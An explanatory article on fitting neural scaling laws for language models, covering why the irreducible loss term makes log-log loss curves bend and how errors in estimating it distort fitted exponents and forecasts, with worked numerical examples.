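# Fitting neural scaling laws as curves, and the difficulty of estimating the irreducible loss

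## What is a neural scaling law, and what is its irreducible loss?

A neural scaling law is an equation that describes how a neural network's prediction error falls as the network grows, trains on more data, or uses more computation in training. Researchers find these laws by training a series of small models, measuring the error of each, and fitting a curve to the measurements. They then extend the curve to sizes that nobody has trained yet. Developers rely on this method because they can typically afford to train a very large model only once (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*).

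A language model's loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The curve has to level off at some positive value, called the irreducible loss. This value is hard to estimate, and an error in it distorts both the curve's estimated steepness and any forecast based on the curve.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words. In the collection of web pages that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses, a word averages 1.4 tokens.

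Three quantities measure the scale of a training run. The number of parameters, N, counts the adjustable numbers inside the network. The number of training tokens, D, measures the data. Compute, C, counts the arithmetic operations that training takes, and for a single pass through the data a simple approximation holds:

C ≈ 6ND

To process one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Chinchilla, built by Hoffmann's team at DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Kaplan's team left the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, out of N, while Hoffmann's team included them, so constants from different papers are not always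 comparable.

### Loss and entropy

The error in a scaling law is usually the cross-entropy loss, L. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the average of this loss over many tokens of text the model has not seen. L is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

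Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the milk into her", and suppose that writers continue it with "tea" half of the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "bowl" a quarter of the time. A model has learned roughly the right words but the wrong proportions:

| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Model's loss on this word (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| coffee | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
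| bowl | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The model's average loss, weighted by how often each word actually comes next, is 1.213 nats. A perfect model would give the true probabilities, but its average loss would still be 1.040 nats because those probabilities don't determine which word comes next. The imperfect model's loss is 0.173 nats higher.

The same split holds for any data distribution P and any model distribution Q. Since 1/Q equals (1/P) × (P/Q), the logarithm separates into two parts, and averaging over tokens drawn from P gives

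average of ln(1/Q) = average of ln(1/P) + average of ln(P/Q)

The left side is the expected cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. A perfect predictor therefore has a loss equal to the entropy, which is above zero for text.

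In real text, the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so the relevant entropy is that of the next token given the preceding ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes this floor on the loss to information that is relevant to the output but missing from the input. In the example, the missing information is what the woman was having for breakfast.

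Some authors report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. The imperfect model above has a perplexity of 3.36 and the perfect one 2.83, as if each were choosing among about three equally likely words. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company published figures for 13 of its models alongside the proposal. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That trend describes loss over calendar time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to the resources used in training.

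### Power laws on log-log axes

A quantity y follows a decreasing power law in x when

y = A·x^(−α)

with A and α positive. Multiplying x by some factor k then multiplies y by k^(−α), whatever the starting point. If α is 0.5, every hundredfold increase in x divides y by ten.

Log-log axes suit this kind of relation. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives

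log y = log A − α·log x

which is the equation of a straight line in log x and log y, with slope −α. The converse holds too: a straight falling line on these axes can only be a power law. A researcher who sees one can read the exponent off with a ruler, which helps to explain why the log-log plot became the usual picture of a scaling law.

The derivation fails if a constant is added to the right-hand side, because the logarithm of a sum cannot be split into a sum of logarithms. The three formulas that have shaped the field differ mainly in whether they include such a constant and how many variables they use.

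### Three formulas, 2020 to 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted pure power laws, with no constant. For models with ample data and long training, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

and similar formulas held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for well-allocated compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Exponents this small make progress expensive: under the formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The constant N_c is the size at which the formula would give a loss of one nat, and it has no deeper meaning, since it changes with the way the text is cut into tokens.

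Under a pure power law, loss approaches zero as scale increases. Kaplan's team saw no departure from this trend at the large end of their data, but wrote that it must level off eventually because language has non-zero entropy. They also imagined appending random tokens to every training text, which would raise every model's loss by a fixed amount that no model could remove. The distance from that noise floor would then measure performance better than the loss itself, and a small reduction in that distance might reflect a large gain in quality.

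Later in 2020 an overlapping team put the floor into the formula. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, paired text and images, and mathematics problems, and fitted a power law plus constant. In the notation used from here on it reads

L = E + A·x^(−α)

where x is parameters, data or compute. E is the irreducible loss, which other papers write as L∞ or L0. The remainder, R = L − E, is the reducible loss, and α is the scaling exponent, the power with which R falls.

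Their simplest case shows what a fitted constant looks like. They shrank about 100 million web photographs to 8 by 8 pixels and had the models predict each picture one colour value at a time. A colour value can be any of 256 levels, so blind guessing would cost ln 256, or 5.55 nats. The fit was

L(N) = 3.12 + (N/80)^(−0.24)

which gives these values:

| Parameters | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Total loss (nats per token) |
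|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.314 | 3.434 |
| 1 million | 0.104 | 3.224 |
| 100 million | 0.034 | 3.154 |

Each hundredfold increase in model size divides the reducible loss by three, but the total loss barely changes. At 100 million parameters, the irreducible loss is about 99 percent of the total. For the same photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, the fit was 2.20 + (N/63)^(−0.13), so a model with 100 million parameters would still have a reducible loss of 0.156 nats per token.

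Henighan and colleagues use the identity above to interpret the constant in their formula as an estimate of the data's entropy, and the power-law term as an estimate of the KL divergence between data and model. By this estimate, an 8 by 8 picture, which has 192 colour values, has an entropy of about 600 nats. The reducible loss of a billion-parameter model is roughly 4 nats per picture, which is why they called such models nearly perfect for images of this size. The interpretation assumes that a transformer with unlimited data, size and compute would reproduce the data distribution exactly. Showing that a fitted constant equals the entropy requires separate evidence.

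Some of that study's results support taking the constant seriously. For the 8 by 8 images, the fit against compute gave a constant of 3.13 and the fit against model size gave 3.12, and most of the other domains showed similar agreement. The exception was the harder mathematics problems, where the two constants were 0.28 and 0.14. The team suspected that weight decay, a training setting, had distorted the compute fit. They reported no constant for language. Even with data from GPT-3, the largest language model they had, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy of text.

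They also found that larger models can keep improving in useful ways after the loss flattens. When they retrained the 32 by 32 image models to classify photographs, the classification loss kept falling as a power of model size, well past the point where the original loss had begun to level off. The last small part of the reducible loss can therefore matter in practice, and it is also the part most sensitive to the value of E.

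The formula that became standard for language models has two variables. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and proposed

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They derived it by comparing three predictors. An ideal predictor, which can be any function, has a loss equal to the entropy of the text, and this is E. The best possible transformer with N parameters does somewhat worse because its size is limited, which gives the term in N. A transformer of that size trained in a single pass through D tokens does worse still, because the data are finite and training stops early, which gives the term in D. This split is exact, but the power-law form of the last two terms is an assumption, which the team motivated with theoretical results for simpler cases. Those results suggested exponents near one half, but the fitted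 exponents were lower. The fitted E was 1.69 nats per token.

The formula's purpose was to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms then shrink at the same rate, and the loss of a compute-optimal model becomes

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where K is another constant. This is again a power law plus constant, with the same E. The floor is different for models that grow while their data stay fixed. Their loss levels off at E + B/D^β, which is higher than E, so a constant fitted to such a series mixes the unpredictability of text with the shortage of data.

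The two-variable formula remains the usual choice. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) treats it as the standard loss model for language models, and reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted runs widens.

### Two claims about fitting the curve

Researchers still commonly fit straight lines to raw losses on log-log axes, which amounts to setting E to zero. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that this is a mistake. They claim that it fits the data much worse and makes the estimated scaling exponent far too small, and that a correct fit to the loss should be visibly curved on those axes.

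*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that a constant slope for L − E on log-log axes is equivalent to a power law plus a constant for L, at least over the range of scales where the power law holds. Researchers could therefore subtract E from every measured loss and fit a straight line to the results, but Barkeshli and colleagues claim that this seldom works in practice. It requires "an extremely accurate estimate of E", above all at large scales, where L − E is small, and researchers often have no such estimate until they have already fitted the curve to L.

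## Why does the loss curve bend on log-log axes, and what does a straight line get wrong?

The constant E makes the loss curve bend on log-log axes. A short calculation shows where the bend is sharpest and that it is slight enough to miss.

### Slope and curvature

The local slope of a loss curve is its steepness at one point on log-log axes, meaning the rate at which ln L changes as ln x changes. A pure power law has the same local slope, −α, everywhere. In the formula

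L = E + A·x^(−α)

E does not vary with x, so only the second term contributes to the rate of change:

dL/d(ln x) = −α·A·x^(−α) = −α(L − E)

Dividing by L converts a change in L into a change in ln L, which gives

local slope = −α(L − E)/L

The fraction (L − E)/L is the reducible share of the loss. At small scales the loss is far above E, so this share is close to one and the slope is close to −α. As scale grows, the share shrinks and the slope moves toward zero, although α stays the same.

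Differentiating the slope with respect to ln x gives the curvature:

curvature = α²E(L − E)/L²

The curvature is α²·u(1 − u), where u = E/L. If E is positive, the curvature is positive at every scale, so the curve keeps flattening. It bends most sharply at L = 2E, where the reducible and irreducible losses are equal and the curvature is α²/4. Because α is squared, a curve with a small exponent bends very gradually.

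### A worked example

The research group Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's two-variable formula to correct what it judged to be minor errors in the original fit. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, set out both versions. With Epoch's constants and unlimited data, so that the data term vanishes, the formula becomes

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478

The table gives its values, along with those of a straight line that passes through the curve at 10^8 and 10^10 parameters.

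| Parameters | Reducible loss (nats) | Loss (nats) | Local slope | Loss on the straight line (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.796 | 2.613 | −0.106 | 2.613 |
| 10^9 | 0.357 | 2.174 | −0.057 | 2.273 |
| 10^10 | 0.160 | 1.978 | −0.028 | 1.978 |
| 10^11 | 0.072 | 1.889 | −0.013 | 1.720 |
| 10^12 | 0.032 | 1.850 | −0.006 | 1.497 |

Every tenfold increase in N cuts the reducible loss by 55 percent. The total loss falls by 17 percent over the first tenfold increase, then by 9, 4.5 and 2 percent, because the reducible loss makes up a shrinking share of the total.

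The curvature is greatest near 9 million parameters, where the loss is 3.63 nats, but the bend extends far on either side. For the slope to shrink from 0.9α to 0.1α, the reducible loss has to fall from 9E to E/9, a factor of 81. With an exponent of 0.3478, this requires a 300,000-fold increase in model size, from about 17,000 parameters to about 5 billion.

The straight line has an exponent of 0.0605, about a sixth of the α that generated the data. Like any line that cuts an upward-bending curve twice, it runs above the curve between the crossings, at 10^8 and 10^10 parameters, and below it everywhere else. Extending the line to larger models therefore always gives a loss that is too low. Near 4 × 10^10 parameters, only four times the size of the larger model used to draw it, the line crosses below E. Under the formula, no model of any size can have a loss that low. At 10^12 parameters, the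 line gives 1.50 nats and the curve gives 1.85.

The error is far larger when a developer uses the line to estimate how big a model must be to reach a given loss. For a loss of 1.85 nats, the line gives 30 billion parameters and the curve gives about 960 billion.

### How the bend escapes notice

Most of this error comes from extrapolation. Over a single tenfold range of sizes, the line and the curve almost coincide. A line that joins the curve's values at 10^8 and 10^9 parameters is at most 1.4 percent (0.033 nats) above the curve. Between 10^9 and 10^10 the largest gap is 0.8 percent, and even in the tenfold range centred on the sharpest part of the bend it is only 2 percent.

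A fitted line comes even closer to the curve, because it can pass slightly above it in the middle and slightly below it at the ends. Between 10^8 and 10^9 parameters, the best line stays within about 0.017 nats of the curve. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their models' loss varied by roughly 0.02 with the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. With one training run at each size, a researcher could not tell a bend this small from noise.

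A wider range makes the bend much easier to see, because the gap between the line and the curve grows roughly as the square of the range's length on a logarithmic axis. Between 10^8 and 10^10 parameters, the line in the table rises 4.5 percent above the curve, or 0.099 nats, which is about five times the variation between seeds. A scaling ladder that spans a hundredfold range should therefore show the bend if it includes some models from the middle.

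The bend is harder to see in plots against compute than in plots against parameters. With Epoch's constants, the reducible loss of compute-optimal models falls as compute grows, with an exponent of only 0.178. Since curvature depends on the square of the exponent, the greatest curvature is about a quarter of that in the worked example. The bend is at most half a percent over a tenfold range of compute and 2 percent over a hundredfold range.

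### Fits with and without the constant

The Pythia language models, which EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each from a text collection called the Pile, provide a direct test on real data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of seven of these models on about 10 million tokens of unseen text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They fitted a pure power law to the six smallest and left out the largest because it did not fit the trend. The exponent was 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan's team had found. One off-trend model is weak evidence of a floor, but a floor would show most clearly in the largest models.

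Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the data for six Pythia models with and without a constant. Including the constant nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error almost tenfold. An extra parameter always reduces the error somewhat, and six points is a small sample. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, an F-test gives only about a 1.5 percent chance of so large an improvement on data that really follow a straight line. This is fairly good evidence for a bend within the fitted range, but it does not show how well either fit would predict the loss of a larger model.

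The slope formula also gives a rough estimate of the Pythia floor. If omitting E halves the exponent, about half of the loss must be reducible over the fitted range. In the worked example, the reducible share at these sizes falls from roughly a third to an eighth. The Pythia fit therefore puts the floor much lower, relative to the loss, than Epoch's constants do. Limited data should instead raise the floor, because with 300 billion tokens the two-variable formula levels off at about 1.95 nats instead of 1.82. The two sets of models used different text and tokens, which may explain part of the disagreement.

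Michaud and colleagues left the constant out of their fit even though their own theory contains one. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose that the k-th skill helps with a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. After n skills, the average loss is approximately

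L = a + (a constant) × n^(−α)

If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, then L as a function of N has the same form. The irreducible loss is then a, the loss that remains on a token after the network has learned the relevant skill.

In the same paper, the team trained small networks on an artificial task, classifying whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. The input fully determines the answer, so a perfect network would have no loss. This means that a is zero and a straight line is the right form. Text does not fully determine its next token, so this argument does not apply to the Pythia models.

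The omitted constant also affects the test of their theory. With a scaling exponent of 0.083, the theory implies that the usefulness of skills falls with rank as a power law with exponent 1.083. The team grouped tokens by how they affected a model's parameters, used the groups as proxies for skills, and measured an exponent of about 1.24. If the scaling exponent were nearly twice as large, the theory would imply about 1.16, which is closer to the measurement. But the team put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with both predictions.

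Henighan and colleagues also used pure power laws for language, with exponents of 0.070 for parameters and 0.048 for compute. They could not get a meaningful estimate of E from the GPT-3 data. They also warned that the largest GPT-3 models had not trained to convergence, so a departure from the line was not necessarily meaningful. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that adding a constant to the fit would raise the exponent of 0.07 much as it did for Pythia, but they did not refit those data.

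Henighan's results are consistent with that expectation. Four of the fits of loss against parameters or compute have no constant: the two for language and two for the captions in models that handle both text and images. Their exponents range from 0.037 to 0.070, while all the fits with a constant have exponents of 0.10 or more. Omitting a constant would lower the exponents in this way, but text and images differ in many other ways, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. The effect of omitting a constant can be large. In the team's fit for 8 by 8 images, only about 3 percent of the loss is reducible at a million parameters, so a line fitted to the total loss around that size would have an exponent of about 0.008 instead of 0.24.

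### The case for a straight line

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and the curve has three. With only four or five training runs, a researcher can usually estimate two numbers much more reliably than three. Over a short range, the line is nearly as accurate as the curve. Using the line also means the researcher doesn't have to report a value for E, which the data may not determine.

Kaplan and colleagues also used a straight line because they inferred from their unbroken trend that the minimum loss, though unknown, was much smaller than the losses they had reached. If E is a small part of the loss, the curve bends little and a line approximates it well. Later fits make this assumption hard to defend. With Epoch's constants, E makes up 84 percent of the loss of a model with a billion parameters and unlimited data.

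Pearce and Song found that studies differ on whether to include a constant term when fitting loss. The GPT-3 paper, for example, fitted loss against compute without one, while several studies of machine translation included one. Pearce and Song recommend including it.

Researchers still use the straight line. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate scaling laws with less compute by stopping unpromising training runs early. They recorded the loss of 90 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters throughout training, then fitted a pure power law to the lowest losses reached for each amount of compute between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. They acknowledge that the result depends on the range of compute and the set of models, so they fix the range in advance.

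A line is easiest to defend in this kind of use, where a bend of 2 percent or less over a hundredfold range of compute may not matter. But Schram and colleagues' results cannot show whether the line is the right form. They measured accuracy as the area between their line, estimated with less compute, and another line fitted to fuller data. A small area means that the two lines agree, but both could miss the same bend. For some tests they also generated artificial losses from Hoffmann's two-variable formula, which has a positive E, and summarised those with a pure power law too.

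In *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks, with 68.5 million to 1 billion parameters, to compress photographs. Their loss combines the number of bits in the compressed picture with a penalty for distortion. They began with a power law plus a constant but then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the losses, which gave an exponent of 0.0147. The line gives a loss of 0.717 at 1 billion parameters and, when they extrapolated it, 0.693 at 10 billion.

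If the floor, E, is positive, the slope of a straight line on log-log axes reflects α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the straight-line fit can be seen as fitting the reducible loss after normalising out the floor. That is incorrect for a positive E, which is an additive term in the loss and cannot be removed by rescaling. The true exponent could be much larger than the fitted 0.0147. If 95 percent of the largest model's loss were irreducible, the same slope at that size would imply an α of about 0.29. Growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would then lower the loss by about 0.018, instead of the 0.024 predicted by the line.

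They also report a correlation of −0.98 between the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of the loss, as evidence of a fairly strong linear relationship. Correlation is a poor test of straightness, because any steadily falling curve that bends only slightly will have a correlation close to −1. The curve in the worked example has a correlation of −0.995 at the same five model sizes, despite its high floor.

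### A local exponent is not the scaling exponent

A straight-line fit gives a local exponent, which describes how steeply the total loss falls over the sizes used in the fit. Because the curve bends, this exponent changes with the range of sizes. The scaling exponent α stays the same as size grows toward the limit, so researchers also call it the asymptotic exponent. A local exponent can accurately describe the slope over the fitted range and still be a bad estimate of α.

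Much of the apparent conflict between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results on compute comes from this difference. Kaplan's team found that the loss fell with an exponent of 0.057 when they kept the batch size fixed. Hoffmann's formula gives the reducible loss an exponent of 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with Epoch's. By the slope formula, a curve with an exponent of 0.178 has a local slope of −0.057 where about a third of the loss is reducible.

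Pearce and Song tested the explanation by simulation. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate training curves for 20 models, with sizes spread over the range that Kaplan's team had studied. Like Kaplan's team, they left the embedding parameters out of the compute and fitted a pure power law to the best losses. The fitted exponent was 0.069 with Epoch's constants and 0.066 with the original ones, close to Kaplan's even though Hoffmann's formula has a floor and a much larger α.

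The simulation also helps explain why Kaplan's team reported a straight trend, even though their models spanned six orders of magnitude in size, which should be enough to make the bend obvious. Pearce and Song found that a pure power law fitted their simulated losses well over this range. It fitted better than a power law plus a constant when compute excluded the embeddings, but worse when they used total compute.

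The reason lies in how the two parameter counts are related. From the shapes of Hoffmann's models, Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. In very small models the second term dominates, so a tenfold increase in N only about doubles the total, and the loss falls slowly. In larger models the embeddings matter less, and the same increase in N adds relatively more parameters. This steepens the curve over the sizes at which the floor is flattening it.

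With this relation, the two effects nearly cancel over much of the range in the worked example. Against N without embeddings, the local slope stays between roughly −0.08 and −0.10 from a thousand to a hundred million parameters, which would look almost straight on a plot. It then flattens to −0.05 by 1.5 billion. Against total parameters, the slope flattens earlier, from −0.24 at a million to −0.11 at a hundred million. The calculation assumes that the relation also holds for models much smaller than Hoffmann's. If it does, Kaplan's team could have seen a nearly straight line over most of their range even though the loss had a high floor.

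Fitting a straight line sets E to zero, which is certainly wrong for text, so it isn't a way around the difficulty of estimating E. The value of E matters because many pairs of E and α give the same loss and slope at one model size but different losses at larger sizes. In the worked example, the loss at 10^9 parameters is 2.174 nats and the local slope is −0.057. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.057 has the same loss and slope there, and so does a curve with E = 1 and α = 0.106. At 10^10 parameters, the pure power law gives 1.91 nats, the curve with E = 1 gives 1.92 and the worked example gives 1.98. At 10^12 parameters, they give 1.47, 1.57 and 1.85.

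Adding a constant does not guarantee a reliable exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues included one in their fits and still found that the fitted values were sensitive to the range of data they chose. With a few noisy runs, a straight line can give steadier predictions near the data than a curve whose constant is poorly determined.

In the worked example, a straight line stays close to the curve only up to about twice the size of the largest fitted model. A line through the losses at 10^9 and 10^10 parameters is 0.02 nats too low at 2 × 10^10, which is about the variation Kaplan's team saw between seeds. At 10^11 it is 0.09 nats too low, which puts it below the irreducible loss E.

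## Why not subtract the irreducible loss first and then fit a line?

The reducible loss, R = L − E, is a straight line on log-log axes only if E is right. Researchers usually estimate E by fitting a power law plus a constant to L, which also gives A and α, so they already have the slope that the line was supposed to provide. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues got E = 1.8172 and both exponents from a single refit of the losses from Hoffmann's experiments.

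Subtraction works well when E is known independently. That is possible in a simulation, where the experimenter sets E, but nobody sets it for natural text. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, simulated a two-class task and flipped 20 percent of the labels at random, so no classifier could have an error rate below 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 gives a straight line once the training set is large enough. With too little data, the classifier does little better than guessing, and the points deviate from the line. Zhao and Ren likewise describe the power law as holding only between an early plateau and the floor.

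### What a wrong constant does

Suppose a researcher subtracts E′ instead of E, and let δ = E − E′. The plotted quantity is then

L − E′ = R + δ

Since δ does not change with x, the slope formula for the raw loss carries over with R + δ in place of L, and the apparent exponent is

α·R/(R + δ)

Fitting a line to the raw loss is the special case E′ = 0, where the error δ is as large as E.

The table applies the formula to the example curve from the previous section, with α = 0.3478 and an error of 0.03 nats. That error is less than 2 percent of E and about one standard error of Epoch's estimate.

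| Parameters | R (nats) | 0.03 as a share of R | Apparent exponent, E′ too low | Apparent exponent, E′ too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.796 | 4% | 0.335 | 0.361 |
| 10^9 | 0.357 | 8% | 0.321 | 0.380 |
| 10^10 | 0.160 | 19% | 0.293 | 0.428 |
| 10^11 | 0.072 | 42% | 0.245 | 0.596 |
| 10^12 | 0.032 | 93% | 0.180 | 4.85 |

If E′ is too low, the plotted curve flattens in the tail, much as the raw loss does. If E′ is too high, the curve steepens and then ends. In the example, it ends at about 1.2 trillion parameters, where L − E′ reaches zero and its logarithm is undefined.

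Barkeshli and colleagues call for an "extremely accurate" estimate of E, and we can use the formula to calculate how accurate it must be. To keep the apparent exponent within 10 percent of α at 10^10 parameters, E′ has to be within about 0.015 nats of E. At 10^12 parameters, it has to be within 0.003 nats, or 0.16 percent of E.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that the slope of a least-squares line is a weighted average of the curve's local slopes, with nonnegative weights. The weights are largest near the middle of the range. For four models between 10^8 and 10^11 parameters, the fitted exponent is 0.30 if E′ is 0.03 nats too low and 0.42 if it is 0.03 nats too high.

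An error in E′ affects the forecast loss less than the exponent, because the researcher adds E′ back at the end. Suppose the line passes through the points at 10^8 and 10^10 parameters. If E′ is 0.03 nats too low, the exponent is 0.32 and the forecast for 10^12 parameters is 0.018 nats too low. If E′ is 0.03 nats too high, the exponent is 0.38 and the forecast is 0.020 nats too high. The forecast error approaches the full 0.03 nats only for even larger models.

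Using a value of E from another study can cause much larger errors, because E depends on the text, the tokens and whatever the researchers held fixed. For example, models that all train on 300 billion tokens have a loss floor above E, and subtracting E instead of that floor would make the exponent at 10^10 parameters appear to be 0.19.

Subtraction magnifies noise between training runs in the same way. A small error in L changes ln(L − E) by that error divided by the reducible loss, R. If the loss varies by 0.02 nats between seeds at every size, the reducible loss varies by 2.5 percent at 10^8 parameters and by 62 percent at 10^12. The total loss varies by about 1 percent at both sizes.

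The largest run also has a strong influence on the slope. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compare fitting a scaling law to linear regression on log-log axes, where runs near the centre of the range matter least. For a line fitted to the five sizes in the table, with the correct E subtracted, a loss 0.02 nats too high at 10^8 parameters changes the exponent by 0.002. The same error at 10^12 lowers it by 0.04, and a loss 0.02 nats too low there raises it by 0.08.

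Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise. It does nothing for an error in E′, which shifts every point by the same amount.

### Choosing the E that makes the points straightest

A researcher without a value for E can try several and keep the one that brings the points closest to a line. This sounds like a way to find E before fitting the curve, but it is a curve fit. With three runs at equally spaced points on the logarithmic size axis, exactly one constant puts L − E on a line:

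E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²)/(L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

It is also the constant in the only power law plus constant that passes through all three losses.

The result depends heavily on the loss of the largest run. For the example curve at 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10 parameters, the formula returns the correct E and an exponent of 0.348. If the loss at 10^10 is 0.02 nats too high, E rises by 0.06 and the exponent becomes 0.39. If it is 0.02 nats too low, E falls by 0.07 and the exponent becomes 0.31. In both cases, the three points lie exactly on a line after E is subtracted.

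With more than three runs, the researcher needs a measure of straightness. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a squared-log objective. For a power law plus constant it is, in the notation used here, the average over all runs of

[ln(L − E) − ln A + α·ln x]²

Subtracting the irreducible loss E and fitting a line can be one step of a longer curve fit. One method holds E fixed while finding the line's slope and intercept by least squares, then adjusts E by gradient descent, changing it a little at a time to reduce the objective. It repeats the two steps until the values settle.

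They chose this objective because it measures relative errors, which count equally at every scale, and because least squares can solve part of the problem exactly. But it gives errors in the raw loss L much more weight in the tail, because for small errors each term is approximately the squared error in L divided by R². In the example, the same error in L counts about 600 times as much at 10^12 parameters as at 10^8.

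Such weights are appropriate if the noise shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss R. The analysis of training noise in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the random variation that builds up late in training may behave roughly like this. Other errors, such as those from a limited test set or from reading losses off a published graph, need not shrink with R. If these errors dominate, the objective gives the most weight to the runs that are least informative about α.

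The objective also has a bias toward low values of E. Lowering E′ makes every L − E′ larger, so the same scatter in L produces less scatter in the logarithm. A sufficiently negative E′ brings the objective arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rule this out by requiring a positive constant, but a weaker bias remains. Suppose the noise is 0.02 nats at each of the five sizes in the table. To a first approximation, the expected sum of the squared terms after fitting the line falls from 0.22 with the true E to 0.11 with an E′ that is 0.03 nats too low, even though the wrong constant bends the underlying curve.

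The curve that best fits real data can also have the wrong constant. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and measured its error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, after showing it ten labelled pictures per class. The raw error rates already looked straight on log-log axes. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, each with its own fitted constant, fit them almost equally well. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fit best, but the one with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the error rates at one to two billion examples. The team concluded that researchers should judge scaling-law parameters by how well they extrapolate.

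### Using the lowest observed loss as E

A simpler substitute for E is the lowest loss in the data. Apart from noise, every measured loss is above E, so this E′ is too high by the reducible loss of the best run. That run has to be left out of the plot because its L − E′ is zero.

At a size k times smaller than the largest model, the apparent exponent is

α/(1 − k^(−α))

In the example, this exponent is 0.44 for a model a hundredth the size of the largest and 0.63 for one a tenth the size, compared with a true value of 0.348. Training larger models lowers E′ but leaves these two numbers unchanged, because the formula depends on model size only through the ratio to the largest. With models of 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10 parameters, the line through the two remaining points, at 10^8 and 10^9, has an exponent of 0.51.

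Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, use this substitute in a few cases. They study how a language model's loss on one set of text relates to its loss on another, and fit

L_y = E_y + K·(L_x − E_x)^κ

where x and y label the two sets. They normally take a model's loss at many points in training and at several sizes, fit each loss as a function of parameters and tokens, and keep the two constants. They then hold these constants fixed while fitting K and κ. For a small number of publicly available models, all the measurements have the same number of parameters or the same number of tokens. No such fit is possible there, so they use the lowest loss instead.

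If both constants come from the same best model, the fitted curve has to end at that model's losses, so it cannot describe any better model. Close to that point, κ also looks like 1 whatever its true value, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance.

This probably does little harm to the study's main result. The substitute is rarely used, and the team mostly compares the positions of curves over observed losses. Changing the training text had about ten times the effect of changing the network's design, measured by the area between the curves. A forecast of a larger model's loss would be much more vulnerable.

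### Plotting the reducible loss after a joint fit

Plotting L − E is legitimate after fitting E, A and α together to the original losses, because the plot then only displays a finished fit. It spreads out the tail, where the raw losses are all just above E, and makes it easier to see whether the errors follow a pattern.

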